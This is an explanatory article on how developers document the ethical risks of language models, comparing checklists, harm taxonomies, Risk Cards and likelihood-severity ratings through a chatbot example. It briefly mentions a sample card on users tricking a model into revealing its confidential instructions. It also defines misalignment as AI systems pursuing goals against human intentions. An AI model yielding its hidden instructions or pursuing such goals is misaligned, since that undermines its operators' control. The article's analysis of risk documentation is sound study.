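# How language model developers identify and document ethical risks, and whether readers understand the result

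## What ethical risk documentation is and whom it serves

Ethical risk documentation is a developer's written record of the harms its model could cause, who would suffer them, and what the developer did in response. Developers publish some of it with the model and keep some internal. It can be a short card, a long report, a questionnaire or a formal assessment. There are many proposed formats but much less evidence that any of them work. In *Improving governance outcomes through AI documentation*, Winecoff and Bogen (2024) reviewed 37 proposed frameworks and 22 papers with empirical findings, and found only limited evidence linking documentation directly to better governance.

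A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to generate, translate or summarise text. Developing a leading general-purpose AI system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of US dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts. Many organisations are therefore downstream developers, a term for anyone who builds a product on a model that others made. One example is a firm whose customer service chatbot runs on another company's model. A model is distinct from the system around it. OpenAI's GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat interface, web access and other components.

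When one company trains a language model and another builds a chatbot with it, neither has all the knowledge needed to foresee harm. The developer knows what data went into the model and which tests it did badly on, while the chatbot company knows who will use the chatbot and what they will ask. Often the two share information only through a document.

### Harm and risk

Suppose an electricity company buys such a chatbot for its website. A customer who has fallen behind on her bills asks whether she can pay in instalments, and the chatbot wrongly answers no. She takes out an expensive loan and ends up poorer. Her loss is a harm, meaning damage to a person, a group, an institution or the environment that a model causes or helps to cause. Here the model helped to cause it, since the lender had a part in it too. The risk, before launch, was the chance of that loss combined with how bad it would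 be. The risk varies between customers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that current systems perform worse in languages that are less common in their training data, so a customer who writes in one of those languages is probably more likely to get a false answer.

*Exploring Human Perceptions of AI Responses* (2025) reports looser definitions from the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, which defines a risk as the chance that harm will occur and a harm as what a risk becomes once it has done damage. These definitions are nearly circular, and they leave out severity. If risk were only the chance of harm, a chatbot that often gets the opening hours wrong would be riskier than one that occasionally gives bad advice about a gas leak.

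### The kinds of document

Many developers first encounter the question of harm in a questionnaire or checklist. These are examples of AI ethics tools, a broad category that includes anything that helps people find and handle the ethical problems of an AI system. *A Scoping Study of Evaluation Practices for Responsible AI Tools* (2024) covers design playbooks, workshop guides, documentation templates, fairness software and third-party audits under the same heading. Structured checklists and impact assessments are common tools for the narrower task of identifying harms, according to *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025).

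An impact assessment is more formal. *Crossing the principle-practice gap in AI ethics with ethical problem-solving* (2024) describes one in which a team first answers screening questions, and the answers determine which longer questionnaires it must complete. For instance, a product that uses personally identifiable information requires the questionnaire on privacy and data protection. The others cover children and adolescents, discrimination, and consumer rights. The questions have preset answers, and the team picks one or more.

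The organisation can keep the answers as an internal record, whereas model cards and system cards are meant for publication. A model card is a structured document that states a model's intended use, performance, limits and ethical considerations. A system card is a longer report that large AI companies publish with a new model, covering its tests, risks and safeguards. OpenAI issued one for GPT-4 in 2023. The boundary between the two is loose, but it is useful to describe the whole system as well as the model because components can behave differently when combined.

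### The origin of the model card

*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) introduced the model card, a document of one or two pages meant to keep people from using a model for jobs it was unfit for. The proposal responded to a series of failures that were discovered only after companies had put their models to use. For example, commercial face recognition software had failed to detect the face of Joy Buolamwini, a graduate student at MIT, and she and others went on to show that such systems made far more errors on darker-skinned women. Nothing in the software's documentation would have warned a buyer. Model cards would resemble the datasheets that makers of electronic components routinely supply, which give test results and operating limits.

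The template has nine sections: model details, intended use, factors (the groups and conditions across which performance may vary), metrics, evaluation data, training data, quantitative analyses, ethical considerations, and caveats and recommendations. Under "ethical considerations" Mitchell and colleagues suggest five matters for developers to explore:

- whether the model uses sensitive data;
- whether it informs, or could inform, decisions about matters central to human life, such as health or safety;
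- what the developers did during development to reduce risks;
- what risks its use may bring, including who might suffer the harms, how likely they are and how large;
- which known uses are especially fraught.

If developers cannot determine who a harm would affect, how likely it is, or how severe it would be, they should record that they considered the question and do not know the answer.

The fourth prompt is central to ethical risk documentation as the field now understands it, but the inventors did little with it in their own examples. They filled in two cards, one for a program that detects smiles in photographs and one for a program that scores comments for toxicity. The ethical considerations section of the first card notes only that the faces belong to celebrities and that the developers inferred no new information about them. The second card's section lists the team's guiding values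 and explains that, for privacy reasons, the model ignores a user's history. Neither section identifies who might be harmed, or how likely or serious the harm would be. Puhlfürß, Butzke and Maalej (2025), in *Model Cards Revisited*, suspect that the template is partly responsible for thin ethical sections in later cards, because it introduced ethical considerations as a vague idea near the end of the document.

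Both examples were also narrow programs. The developers of a smile detector can list its likely uses in a few lines, but a language model has too many possible uses to list, and each new use could harm different people.

### Making developers think and informing others

Documentation has two purposes, and *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018), a related proposal, states them most clearly. Datasheets should help the people who create a dataset reflect carefully on their assumptions and on potential harms, and should give the people who use it the information they need to make an informed decision. To encourage reflection, creators are asked to read all the questions before they collect any data, and the questions are worded to discourage yes/no answers. The paper also advises against automating the process, because filling in the datasheet by hand gives creators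 a chance to change course.

Mitchell and colleagues intended model cards to prompt developers to reflect on ethical risks as well as to inform readers. They consider this reflection worthwhile even when it yields no precise solution. But they designed the card to accompany a finished model, after a review has concluded that the foreseeable benefits outweigh the foreseeable risks. By then, a developer who notices a harm has fewer chances to address it.

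Winecoff and Bogen make the same distinction between process and artifact. Writing the document can change its producers, and the finished text can inform its consumers. But producers can reflect on ethical risks while writing without recording those thoughts for readers. In *Using Model Cards for ethical reflection on machine learning models*, Nunes, Barbosa and colleagues (2024) had eight people with machine learning experience fill in model cards while thinking aloud. The participants talked about the individuals their system might affect, but none of those remarks appeared on the cards. One participant concluded that using applicants' age was unfair, yet left age among the variables on the card without comment. When asked afterwards, all eight said they had left out nothing they considered relevant. The exercise was small and used imaginary systems for loans and university admissions,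 so it cannot show how often the same thing happens with language models.

Documentation can also be useful when nobody has thought about harm. Software could accurately fill in a model's training data, test scores and licence, which would help a downstream developer. Winecoff and Bogen report that practitioners often ask for as much automation as possible, but that it is hard to automate recording the reasons behind a design decision, which matter a great deal for judging potential harms.

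Outsiders may not be able to use risk documentation even when developers have thought hard and written everything down. People inside a company tend to skim a document and then arrange a meeting, where they can clear up anything they didn't understand. A firm that builds on another company's model usually cannot ask the original team about what the document omits or leaves unclear.

The two jobs therefore need different evidence. A developer's report that a questionnaire made her aware of risks she had missed is evidence about the first job, but only readers can show whether the resulting card informs them.

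The split is imperfect because documents can also make readers think. In one experiment that Winecoff and Bogen review, practitioners who had documentation for a dataset were more likely to raise ethical concerns unprompted than those who had none. Both groups struggled to turn their concerns into a plan.

### The readers and their decisions

An outside reader is anyone who is expected to use the documentation but did not help write it or build the model. Mitchell and colleagues hoped model cards would reach a wide range of these readers, including software developers, policymakers, and people affected by a model who might use its card to seek a remedy. Puhlfürß and colleagues observe that readers on model-sharing platforms are often other developers. Five kinds of reader matter most here, and each has a different decision to make.

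| Reader | Decision | In the case of the electricity company's chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Downstream developer | Whether to build on the model, and which safeguards to add | Should the chatbot answer questions about debt, or pass them to staff? |
| Buyer | Whether to adopt the finished product for a given purpose | Is it good enough for customers who write in a less common language? |
| Regulator | Whether to intervene | Do the false answers break consumer law? |
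| Auditor | Whether the developer's claims are true | Did the tests behind the published error rate include questions about debt? |
| Affected person | Whether to accept an outcome or contest it | Was the wrong answer a known weakness, and who is responsible? |

People can be affected by an AI system without using it. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) defines an affected stakeholder as someone indirectly affected by an AI system's decisions or outputs. For example, a tenant is affected when her landlord relies on a chatbot's summary of her application, and she may never learn that a model was involved. Even users often don't know that the documents exist. In *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?* (2026), Smith, Chopra and colleagues surveyed 400 people and found that 29% of end-users knew of or had used system cards, compared with 73% of people who build AI products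 and 68% of policymakers.

Auditors know developers' risk documentation well but cannot rely on it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues that public information rarely gives the precise conditions of a test and rarely lets an outsider tell whether the company softened or withheld bad results. For an auditor, a system card is a set of claims to check against non-public records.

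A single document for all five groups of readers is easier to keep up to date but may suit none of them. Separate versions fit their readers better, but they take more work and can leave people unsure which one is authoritative. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) tries a compromise for test results, presenting one set of records in two views, one for technical evaluators and one for regulators and non-technical readers. People interviewed about it were mostly positive, but its usability has not yet been tested systematically.

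### From a possible harm to a reader's decision

Five things must happen before any of these readers can act on a risk. First, someone on the team must identify it, for instance by thinking of customers in debt. Second, someone must describe and rate it by working out who would lose what, how likely that is and how bad it would be. Third, someone must record it in words a stranger could follow. Fourth, the company must publish that part of the record, and lawyers or a communications department may disagree with the engineers about doing so. Finally, an outsider must find the document, read it and understand it roughly as intended.

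A failure at any step leaves the reader uninformed, and the failures look alike from the outside. If a card doesn't mention debt, the team may never have thought of it, may have discussed it and judged it too unlikely to write down, or may have written it down and seen it cut before publication. Even when the first four steps succeed, the fifth can fail because readers misunderstand the card. In 2018, Mitchell and colleagues proposed improving the cards by studying how different readers interpret and use model information.

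## Questionnaires and lists that prompt developers to think of harms

Somebody on the team has to think of customers in debt before anyone can rate or document the risk to them. Questionnaires and lists of harms can make that more likely, and many exist. In *Evaluation of AI Ethics Tools in Language Models*, Silva, Moreira and colleagues (2025) collected 213 AI ethics tools and looked for ones that could help individual developers document the ethical problems of a finished language model. Eight met their criteria, and they picked four to study: Model Cards, IBM's FactSheets, an EU expert group's ALTAI and Microsoft's Harms Modeling.

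### Four questionnaires

The model card template has nine sections, in which Silva and colleagues count 25 fields. The direct question about harm is in the ethical considerations section, but other sections also cover information relevant to harm. The "intended use" section has a field for unsuitable uses, which Mitchell and colleagues modelled on the warning labels on food and toys. Under "factors", developers list the groups and conditions for which performance may vary, state which of them they tested, and explain any difference between the two lists. Under "caveats", they note relevant groups that were missing from the test data.

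These fields can reveal more than the ethics section. For example, the test results on the sample card for the toxicity scorer suggest who might be harmed, because they show that the first version did badly on comments containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian".

*FactSheets* (Arnold, Bellamy and colleagues, 2018) proposed a longer form for whole AI services, such as online transcription. The form follows the model of declarations in which manufacturers state that a product meets a standard. Its 119 questions fall under five headings: statement of purpose, basic performance, safety (unintended harms), security (deliberate harms such as attacks), and lineage (the history of the data and models). Many questions have follow-ups, and suppliers may answer "N/A" or "Proprietary". The finished document consists of the questions and the supplier's answers. Suppliers can add test results later but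 cannot remove any.

Arnold and colleagues filled in a sheet for an invented fingerprint-checking service, and some answers are much more thorough than others. Under known bias and safety risks, the supplier admits that the service works less well for children and people with a history of manual labour, that people without fingerprints cannot use it, and that there is no means of redress. The next question and its follow-ups cover consent, the risks to individuals, the trade-offs between their rights and business interests, and their ability to opt out. The supplier replies only that its training data came from databases on the internet and that it made no further checks. It simply answers "No" when asked whether the service can explain its outputs.

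The High-Level Expert Group on AI, 52 people whom the European Commission brought together, wrote *The Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI)* (2020). Silva and colleagues count 142 questions in it, while *From P4 medicine to P5 medicine* counts 63, probably leaving out the sub-questions. After a pilot, the expert group shortened the list and used fewer adjectives that people could interpret in different ways.

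The group recommends that a team from several professions answer the questions together, after a separate assessment of the system's effects on fundamental rights. ALTAI has seven parts:

- human agency and oversight;
- technical robustness and safety;
- privacy and data governance;
- transparency;
- diversity, non-discrimination and fairness;
- societal and environmental well-being;
- accountability.

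Most of the questions can be answered yes or no, and many come in pairs. One pair covers whether users could be unsure if they are talking to a human, and whether the team has told them they are talking to a machine.

ALTAI includes no sample of a finished document. Its web version turns the answers into a diagram with a score for each of the seven requirements, plus a list of recommended steps. Radclyffe, Ribeiro and Wortham (2023) point out in *The assessment list for trustworthy artificial intelligence* that users cannot see how much each answer counts towards the scores. *Augmented intelligence with voice assistance and automated machine learning in Industry 5.0* describes how one team used the web version to assess a voice-assisted system for industry. The system scored lower on human oversight and societal well-being than on the other five requirements, but the team got no recommendations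 for either.

In Harms Modeling, the developer describes the system's purpose and uses, works out whom it affects, and then goes through a catalogue of harms. The catalogue, Microsoft's *Types of harm*, lists 39 harms in four groups: injury, denial of important services, infringement of human rights, and erosion of social and democratic structures. Each harm has a short description, one or more questions and an example, such as a chatbot that people rely on for mental health counselling instead of a trained professional. Silva and colleagues count 94 questions, nearly all open-ended. The developer then rates the harms, for instance by severity and probability. Microsoft gives no template for writing up the answers, so Silva and colleagues designed their own.

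Suppose the team behind the electricity company's chatbot works through all four tools. The answers in this table are invented, but each would be a natural reply to the question beside it.

| Tool | Question | Answer for the chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Model Cards | "What risks may be present in model usage?" | Customers in arrears may get false answers about payment plans. We do not know how often. |
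| FactSheets | "Is there any mechanism for redress if individuals are negatively affected?" | No. |
| ALTAI | "Could the AI system affect human autonomy by generating over-reliance by end-users?" | Yes. |
| Harms Modeling | "How could sole dependence on an artificial agent impact a person?" | A customer who cannot reach our staff may take the chatbot's "no" as final and borrow at high interest, although we do offer instalments. |

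### Direct and reflective questions

Silva and colleagues call a question direct if a yes or no can answer it, and reflective if the developer has to describe something. In their example, asking whether the team had any concerns about bias during development is direct, while asking which concerns it took into account is reflective because the developer has to name them. Under this scheme, ALTAI is direct, Harms Modeling is reflective, and FactSheets is a mixture.

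The ALTAI answer in the table is true but almost useless to someone outside the team. The follow-up question is whether the team has procedures to prevent over-reliance, and a second "yes" could mean a disclaimer in small print or a rule that every question about debt goes to a human. The Harms Modeling answer describes who is harmed, how, and what they lose, so a reader could act on it, for example by asking the company to show its payment options next to every answer about bills.

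Some direct questions require very little of developers. For example, one question in ALTAI is whether the team considered a mechanism for including a wide range of stakeholders. A team that considered one but never spoke to a customer could truthfully answer yes.

But direct questions have an advantage when a developer would rather not discuss something. The "No" about redress is a clear admission that a regulator could use. In a paragraph about dependence on the chatbot, the same team could leave redress out and nobody would notice. Yes/no answers are also easy to count and compare between products, which makes a scoring diagram like ALTAI's possible. And asking a team which concerns it had implies that it had some, so a team that never thought about bias may feel obliged to make up a respectable worry after the fact.

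Answers to direct questions are harder to turn into a readable document. Silva and colleagues found ALTAI difficult to write up clearly because of its yes/no format. Their ALTAI and FactSheets documents also had to include the questions, since an answer like "No" is meaningless without one, and the added text made the documents harder to read than a model card.

A form can combine the two approaches by asking for a yes or no and then for support for that answer. *From P4 medicine to P5 medicine* argues that a closed answer to an ALTAI question is insufficient and that designers should also justify choosing one safeguard over another. *Ethical Considerations on Artificial Intelligence, Health and Health Care* pairs ALTAI's requirements with evidence that a team could produce, such as escalation policies and staff training materials for human oversight. With such a form, the electricity company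 would have to attach its rule for passing debt questions to a human, and an outsider could judge whether the rule was any good. The sample FactSheet suggests that follow-up questions work only if somebody insists on an answer to each one.

### Harm taxonomies

A harm taxonomy is an ordered list of kinds of harm. Unlike a questionnaire, it may contain no questions, so the developer has to go down the list and ask whether her model could cause each harm. Researchers also use taxonomies as coding schemes to sort the harms they find in documents or interviews.

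Silva and colleagues used a list of risks from *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2021) to check which harms the four questionnaires had brought up. Weidinger and colleagues, most of them at the AI company DeepMind, identified 21 risks in six areas, drawing on research in fields from linguistics to race and gender studies, on news reports and on their own experience. For each risk, they describe the problem, give a short invented exchange with a chatbot, and mark whether people have already observed the risk or only anticipate it.

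They also explain how the harms in each area arise. Misinformation, for example, arises when a model assigns a high probability to a false statement. Knowing the origin of a harm can help developers find a remedy. If a model leaks private details because they were in its training data, the developer can try to remove them before training.

*The AI risk repository* (Slattery and colleagues, 2024), known as the MIT AI Risk Repository, is a list built from other lists and covers all kinds of AI. Six of its seven domains roughly match the areas that Weidinger and colleagues chose.

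| Area in Weidinger and colleagues | Number of risks | One of the risks | Closest domain in *The AI risk repository* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination, exclusion and toxicity | 4 | Worse performance for some social groups | Discrimination and toxicity |
| Information hazards | 3 | Leaks of private information | Privacy and security |
| Misinformation harms | 3 | Bad medical or legal advice | Misinformation |
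| Malicious uses | 4 | Cheaper disinformation campaigns | Malicious actors and misuse |
| Human-computer interaction harms | 3 | Too much trust in a chatbot that seems human | Human-computer interaction |
| Automation, access and environmental harms | 4 | Lower job quality and more inequality | Socioeconomic and environmental harm |
| None | 0 | None | AI system safety, failures and limitations |

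The customer who took out the loan could appear in several rows. The false answer about instalments is misinformation. If the chatbot got it wrong because she wrote in a less common language, it also counts as worse performance for some groups. If she believed it because the chatbot sounded like a person, it is also a human-computer interaction harm. This overlap causes few problems when a team uses the list as a prompt, since the team has three chances to think of her. It causes more difficulty for researchers who want to count harms, because they must decide which row to put her in.

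Weidinger and colleagues chose to cover the operation of language models but not their training, so they omit the working conditions of the people who label training data. They also chose to exclude models that combine language with images or robotics, risks that depend on capabilities several years in the future, and risks that depend on a specific application. The last exclusion is a serious gap for a downstream developer. The electricity company's worst problems probably come from what its customers ask about, such as arrears, which a list for language models in general will not include.

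The list is also old. Weidinger and colleagues finished it in the summer of 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and described it as a starting point that would need updating. Other researchers have added to it. Silva and colleagues kept all 21 risks and added three for models in Portuguese. One is poor performance in the language, and the other two are failures to represent the culture and society of Brazil and of Portuguese speakers in general.

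*A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025) describes a version of *The AI risk repository* with 777 risks from 43 earlier taxonomies. The updated version has 1,725 risks. Slattery and colleagues sorted 1,506 of these, or 87%, into the seven domains and their 24 subdomains. A separate scheme classifies risks by whether a human or an AI system causes them, whether the cause is intentional, and whether they arise before or after deployment.

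The domain with no match in the older list includes misalignment (AI systems pursuing goals that conflict with human intentions), dangerous capabilities, the welfare of AI systems, and risks from several AI systems interacting. Weidinger and colleagues left out some of these risks as too far off.

A list compiled from existing taxonomies leaves out any harm that those taxonomies leave out, however common it is. The repository is also a poor checklist for a small team. Its 1,725 entries are too many to go through for a customer service chatbot, and its 24 subdomains are too broad to make developers think of a specific harm such as debt on their own.

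### General lists and local knowledge

A single list for every model has to leave out most of what is specific to any one of them. Arnold and colleagues acknowledged at the start that one comprehensive set of questions was probably infeasible, because the context and the industry often determine what a form should cover. The examples in Harms Modeling, for instance, include automatic doors, drones and video game avatars, and a language model developer must work out for herself how they relate to her model.

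Silva and colleagues interviewed developers of models built for Portuguese and noticed that neither Model Cards nor Harms Modeling has questions about accents, slang, regional expressions or performance across several languages, all of which are important for a language model. Weidinger and colleagues illustrate the last of these with an imagined model that can explain in English whether dolphins are fish or mammals, but answers in Czech that it does not know.

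Differences within a language are easier to overlook. Dialect and slang vary with class and education, and Weidinger and colleagues note that anti-discrimination law typically does not protect people on those grounds. A form that follows legal categories will therefore tend to omit them. ALTAI's preliminary questions on fundamental rights include language and social origin among the grounds of discrimination. But a team in São Paulo could answer that its chatbot does not discriminate by language because all its customers write Portuguese, and never think of those who write in a regional dialect.

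The team may not learn about problems from complaints either, because people adapt. Users who find that a system handles their dialect badly often switch to more standard language, so the developers see nothing wrong. Weidinger and colleagues suggest asking users how they change their wording to get a useful answer, instead of whether they can get one.

No one could simply add the missing entries to a central list, because stereotypes change over time and differ from place to place. Caste, for instance, underlies discrimination in India but not in most of the world. According to Weidinger and colleagues, no research team can know every relevant stereotype, and researchers may discover some only through long fieldwork in the place concerned.

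The interviews support this case less firmly than the paper's abstract suggests. The abstract concludes that the tools did not help identify potential harms particular to Portuguese. In a pilot with three developers of a model called CAPIVARA, two said that none of the four tools had addressed the poor representation of Brazilian culture. But in the main study, which used only Model Cards and Harms Modeling, seven of ten developers said that one of these two tools had addressed it.

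Four in ten developers picked Model Cards as the better tool for poor performance in Portuguese, while at most one in ten picked it for any of the 21 general risks. This is likely because the "factors" section requires developers to name the conditions under which performance varies. A developer of a Portuguese model would naturally think of language, even though the form doesn't mention it.

Defenders of general lists can reply that specialists also overlook harms. Two of the three CAPIVARA developers had assessed the ethics of their model before the study. They said they had considered only two issues, and that the questionnaires had helped them discover other important ones. This evidence is weak because the developers belonged to the same research group as their interviewers. They also sat through eleven sessions of up to an hour each, and that much discussion of ethics might have revealed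 new harms without any questionnaire.

Still, the reply is plausible, because expertise is narrow. Someone who knows a lot about regional speech may never have thought about energy use or people's credit. One of Microsoft's questions is about how a technology might affect someone's ability to maintain a credit score. It could prompt the chatbot team to consider the customer with unpaid bills, whose situation an expert on dialect would be unlikely to raise.

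Differences in what developers already know largely explain the disagreement. A list can remind developers of what they know, but it cannot give them local knowledge. For example, the prompt "worse performance for some social groups" is close to useless to a developer who doesn't know how people in the north-east of Brazil write. Silva and colleagues want a new tool for language models that takes account of language, culture and country, and software can already suggest harms for a particular system. Another remedy is to change who answers the questions. ALTAI suggests including front-line staff, and Weidinger and colleagues want affected groups to take part. For the electricity company, a general list and an afternoon with the call-centre staff might be enough, since the staff talk every week to customers who cannot pay their bills.

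## How a harm is described and rated

A team that goes through a checklist, or spends an afternoon with call-centre staff, ends up with a list of worries, many of them as vague as the typical "may be biased". Nobody can test that entry, estimate how often the problem happens or decide what to do about it. A usable entry states what the model does, in which use, to whom, under what conditions and with what result.

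The developer of a hypothetical chatbot that gives legal advice to the public could replace "may be biased" with "When tenants describe a dispute in non-standard English, the chatbot more often tells them they have no case, and some of them give up claims they would have won." A tester could then write up the same dispute in two dialects and compare the answers.

Microsoft's *Foundations of assessing harm*, an introduction to Harms Modeling, suggests four sentence patterns for this step. Filled in for the legal chatbot, they might read:

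- **Intended use:** If tenants use the chatbot for housing disputes, they could stop going to a free law clinic that would have found them a better defence.
- **Unintended use:** If a defendant tries to use the chatbot to prepare for a criminal trial, he could plead guilty without learning that he has a defence.
- **System error:** If the chatbot gives the wrong deadline for appealing against an eviction, a tenant could lose her home.
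- **Misuse:** A landlord could use the chatbot to write letters full of invented legal threats and frighten tenants into leaving.

Only the wrong deadline is a malfunction, so a team that looked only for errors would miss the other harms. However, the patterns have no place to state the conditions under which a harm occurs. For example, a wrong deadline does not harm a tenant who calls the court to check it.

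### Risk Cards

Derczynski, Kirk and colleagues (2023) proposed a fuller format in *Assessing Language Model Deployment with Risk Cards*. They considered harm taxonomies too broad for assessing a single product, and model cards too narrow, because many models share the same risks. A Risk Card therefore describes one risk, and anyone can reuse it for another model. They also distinguish a harm, such as a chemical burn, from a hazard that could cause it, such as bleach. With language models, the hazard is a behaviour, for example stating false deadlines.

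The card has eight fields. The entries on the right are invented.

| Field | What goes in it | Entry for the legal chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Title | A name for the risk | Wrong legal deadline |
| Description | What the risk is, where it arises and which groups it affects | The model gives a later deadline than the law does. People without a lawyer are most exposed. |
| Categorisation | The risk's place in existing taxonomies | Material harm from false information; economic loss |
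| Harm types | Pairs of a person and a kind of harm | Reader, financial; provider, legal |
| Harm references | Publications, real cases, places where the output is illegal | A ruling against a tenant who appealed late on a chatbot's advice |
| Actions required for harm | What has to happen before anyone suffers | The reader faces a real deadline, believes the answer, checks with nobody and files late |
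| Sample prompt and output | A real exchange, preferably without the model's name | A question about appealing against an eviction, and an answer of 28 days where the law allows 14 |
| Notes | Anything else | Sets of legal questions suitable for testing |

Derczynski and colleagues list five groups who could suffer harm in the "harm types" field: the model's provider, its developers, people who read the output, people who publish it, and outsiders the text describes. The paper takes five categories of harm from an earlier taxonomy, such as unfair allocation of resources and worse service for some groups, and adds legal harm. But one sample card lists psychological harm to readers and another lists financial harm to developers, and neither term is among the six.

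"Actions required for harm" is probably the most useful field. Some text, such as a demeaning stereotype, does damage as soon as someone reads it, while other text does damage only if someone acts on it. One sample card covers users who trick a model into revealing its confidential instructions. Harm follows only if an outsider extracts the real instructions, realises they are real, and exploits them. Listing these conditions can also suggest a remedy. If a tenant is harmed only if she doesn't check the answer with anyone, the company could print the court's phone number under every answer about deadlines.

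Each card needs a citation or a realistic scenario showing how the risk causes harm. Derczynski and colleagues say a card may be unnecessary where there is no clear evidence of harm. This keeps out speculation, but it could give a team an excuse to ignore a harm that nobody has suffered yet.

To assess a product, a team picks the relevant cards, finds testers who know the subject, and has them probe the model by hand. The testers record how many prompts they tried and which ones produced a problem. Derczynski and colleagues prefer this to automatic scoring, partly because scoring programs become outdated as language changes. Some programs marked any message containing "toot" as profane, which caused errors on Mastodon, a social network where a post is called a toot. However, manual testing is expensive and exposes testers to a lot of unpleasant text.

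A Risk Card has no field for likelihood or severity, although the paper defines risk as a combination of the two. The omission makes sense for a reusable card. False information may be a high risk when people ask about politics and a low one when they are writing fiction, so each team has to do its own rating.

### Rating the harm

Harms Modeling includes a rating step. Microsoft defines four factors:

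- severity, or how acutely the technology could affect someone's well-being;
- scale, or how widely people could feel the effect;
- probability, or how likely the effect is;
- frequency, or how often a person or group would experience it.

In Microsoft's sample worksheet, each type of harm has an overall potential of low, moderate or high. For instance, privacy loss is rated high and economic loss is rated low. The guidance gives no formula for deriving this rating from the four factors.

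Suppose that 0.1% of the legal chatbot's conversations contain a harmful error, meaning one that would hurt a user who acted on it. The expected number is 200,000 × 0.001 = 200 a month. If the errors were independent, the count would fall between roughly 170 and 230 in most months. In practice it could vary much more, because a model that has one deadline wrong may repeat the error to everyone who asks about it.

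Two careful teams can rate the same chatbot risk differently without either making a mistake. Suppose one conversation in 1,000 contains a harmful error. One team rates the probability "low" because a person who uses the chatbot ten times has only about a 1% chance of encountering such an error. The other team rates it "high" because about 200 of these errors are practically certain to occur across all users in a month. The teams can also disagree about severity if one rates the typical error (a wasted court fee) and the other rates the worst (a lost home).

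Defining the labels in advance helps less than one might expect, because a rating can still depend on a small difference in measurement or on the unit of counting. *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?* (Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu, 2015) uses frequency bands adapted from Britain's National Health Service. "Medium" starts at 0.1%, exactly the chatbot's error rate, so a team that measured 0.09% would have to write "low". The top band is for events that will undoubtedly happen, and the chatbot's errors belong there if the team counts by the month instead of by the conversation.

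The error rate is also hard to estimate. If one in 1,000 conversations contains a harmful error, a lawyer who reads 1,000 randomly chosen conversations has a 37% chance of finding none.

A label such as "low" is easy to clarify by writing the number and its unit beside it, as in "low (0.1% of conversations, about 200 a month)". Readers who disagree with the label can then replace it with their own.

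### Likelihood times severity

Teams commonly combine the ratings by multiplying likelihood by severity. This is sound when both are real quantities, because the product is the expected loss. Suppose 10 of the 200 errors each month concern eviction deadlines and cost £20,000 each, while the other 190 concern court fees and cost £150 each. If every user acts on the advice, the deadline errors cost £200,000 a month, about seven times the £28,500 cost of the fee errors.

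Teams often have only labels, however. SCSP's *Calculating Magnitude of Each Specific Harm/Benefit*, part of a framework for assessing AI systems, lets users score severity and likelihood on a rating scale and multiply the scores. Say the chatbot team counts low as 1, moderate as 2 and high as 3. For likelihood, fewer than 50 errors a month is low and more than 500 is high. For severity, a loss under £100 is low and one over £5,000 is high.

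| Error | Likelihood | Severity | Score | Expected monthly loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong deadline | Low (1) | High (3) | 3 | £200,000 |
| Wrong fee | Moderate (2) | Moderate (2) | 4 | £28,500 |

The scores put the smaller risk first. The labels are ordinal, so they give an order but not the distances between levels. A lost home costs 133 times as much as a wrong fee here, yet its severity score is only one and a half times as high. The ranking therefore depends on an arbitrary choice of numbers. If the team had numbered the levels 1, 2 and 5, which keeps the same order, the deadlines would have scored 5 and the fees 4, putting the larger risk first.

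*What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008) is the best-known critique of this kind of rating. A risk matrix is a table that assigns a priority to each combination of frequency and severity. Cox showed that typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction (for example, under 10%) of randomly chosen pairs of hazards. They can also be "worse than useless" when frequent hazards are mild and severe ones are rare.

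A simple case shows how. Let frequency and severity each run from 0 to 1, and call anything above 0.5 high. The matrix gives "high" to hazards that are high on both, "low" to hazards that are low on both, and "medium" to the rest. Now suppose that all the hazards lie on the line

frequency = 0.75 − severity.

In this example, the severity and frequency of each hazard add up to 0.75, and its true risk is the product of the two. A hazard with a severity of 0.375 and a frequency of 0.375 has a true risk of about 0.14, but the matrix rates it low. A hazard with a severity of 0.7 and a frequency of 0.05 has a true risk of only 0.035, but the matrix rates it medium. Every hazard rated medium in this example has a smaller true risk than every hazard rated low, so a team deciding which of two such hazards is larger would be right more often by choosing at random than by using the matrix.

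This pattern is common. Vatanpour and colleagues point out that severe hazards are often rare because people have already worked to prevent them. They tried a risk matrix on 12 infections that can spread through donated blood, using Canadian data, and found the expected negative correlation between frequency and severity (−0.81). Even so, every infection the matrix rated medium had a higher calculated risk than every one it rated low, though risks within the low group differed by a factor of 1,000. The matrix produced a wrong ranking only when they added hypothetical infections generated from a curve fitted to the data. They conclude that people should keep using matrices to inform decisions but not to drive them. This was a lenient test because the severity figures came from the researchers' own category judgements.

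Defenders of simple scales mostly argue that the rating isn't their main benefit. Julian Talbot (2018), who writes about risk management, accepts that risk matrices have many limitations, but values them for starting a discussion that may be more useful than the rating. Microsoft's *Identify potential harms* gives an example of such a discussion, about a kitchen assistant that might give cooking times that leave food undercooked or supply a recipe for a lethal poison. The poison is more severe, but undercooked food is much more likely, and Microsoft leaves the team to decide which harm to rank higher, perhaps with advice from lawyers.

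*Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) argues instead for fully quantitative assessment, with ranges and probability distributions. This is mostly feasible for the legal chatbot, because the company has the conversations and can give an estimate, such as "between 100 and 400 harmful errors a month", that somebody can later check. It is much less feasible for a demeaning stereotype, because that harm has no obvious unit. A label may be the best rating anyone can give it, but the team shouldn't multiply that label by other ratings.

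### Model, user and society

The calculation above assumed that every user acts on the chatbot's answers. Whether they do is a separate question from whether the answers are wrong. *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger et al., 2023) distinguishes three levels of evaluation: the system's capability by itself, human interaction with it, and its systemic impact on society.

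To test the legal chatbot's capability, researchers would ask it 1,000 legal questions and count the wrong answers. At the level of human interaction, they would find out whether tenants believe those answers. If a quarter of the 200 affected users act on the error, 50 people a month come to harm. These 50 are likely to be poorer than the other 150, because tenants who can afford a lawyer will probably check the answer. The model could therefore do more damage to poor tenants than to rich ones even if it is equally accurate for both.

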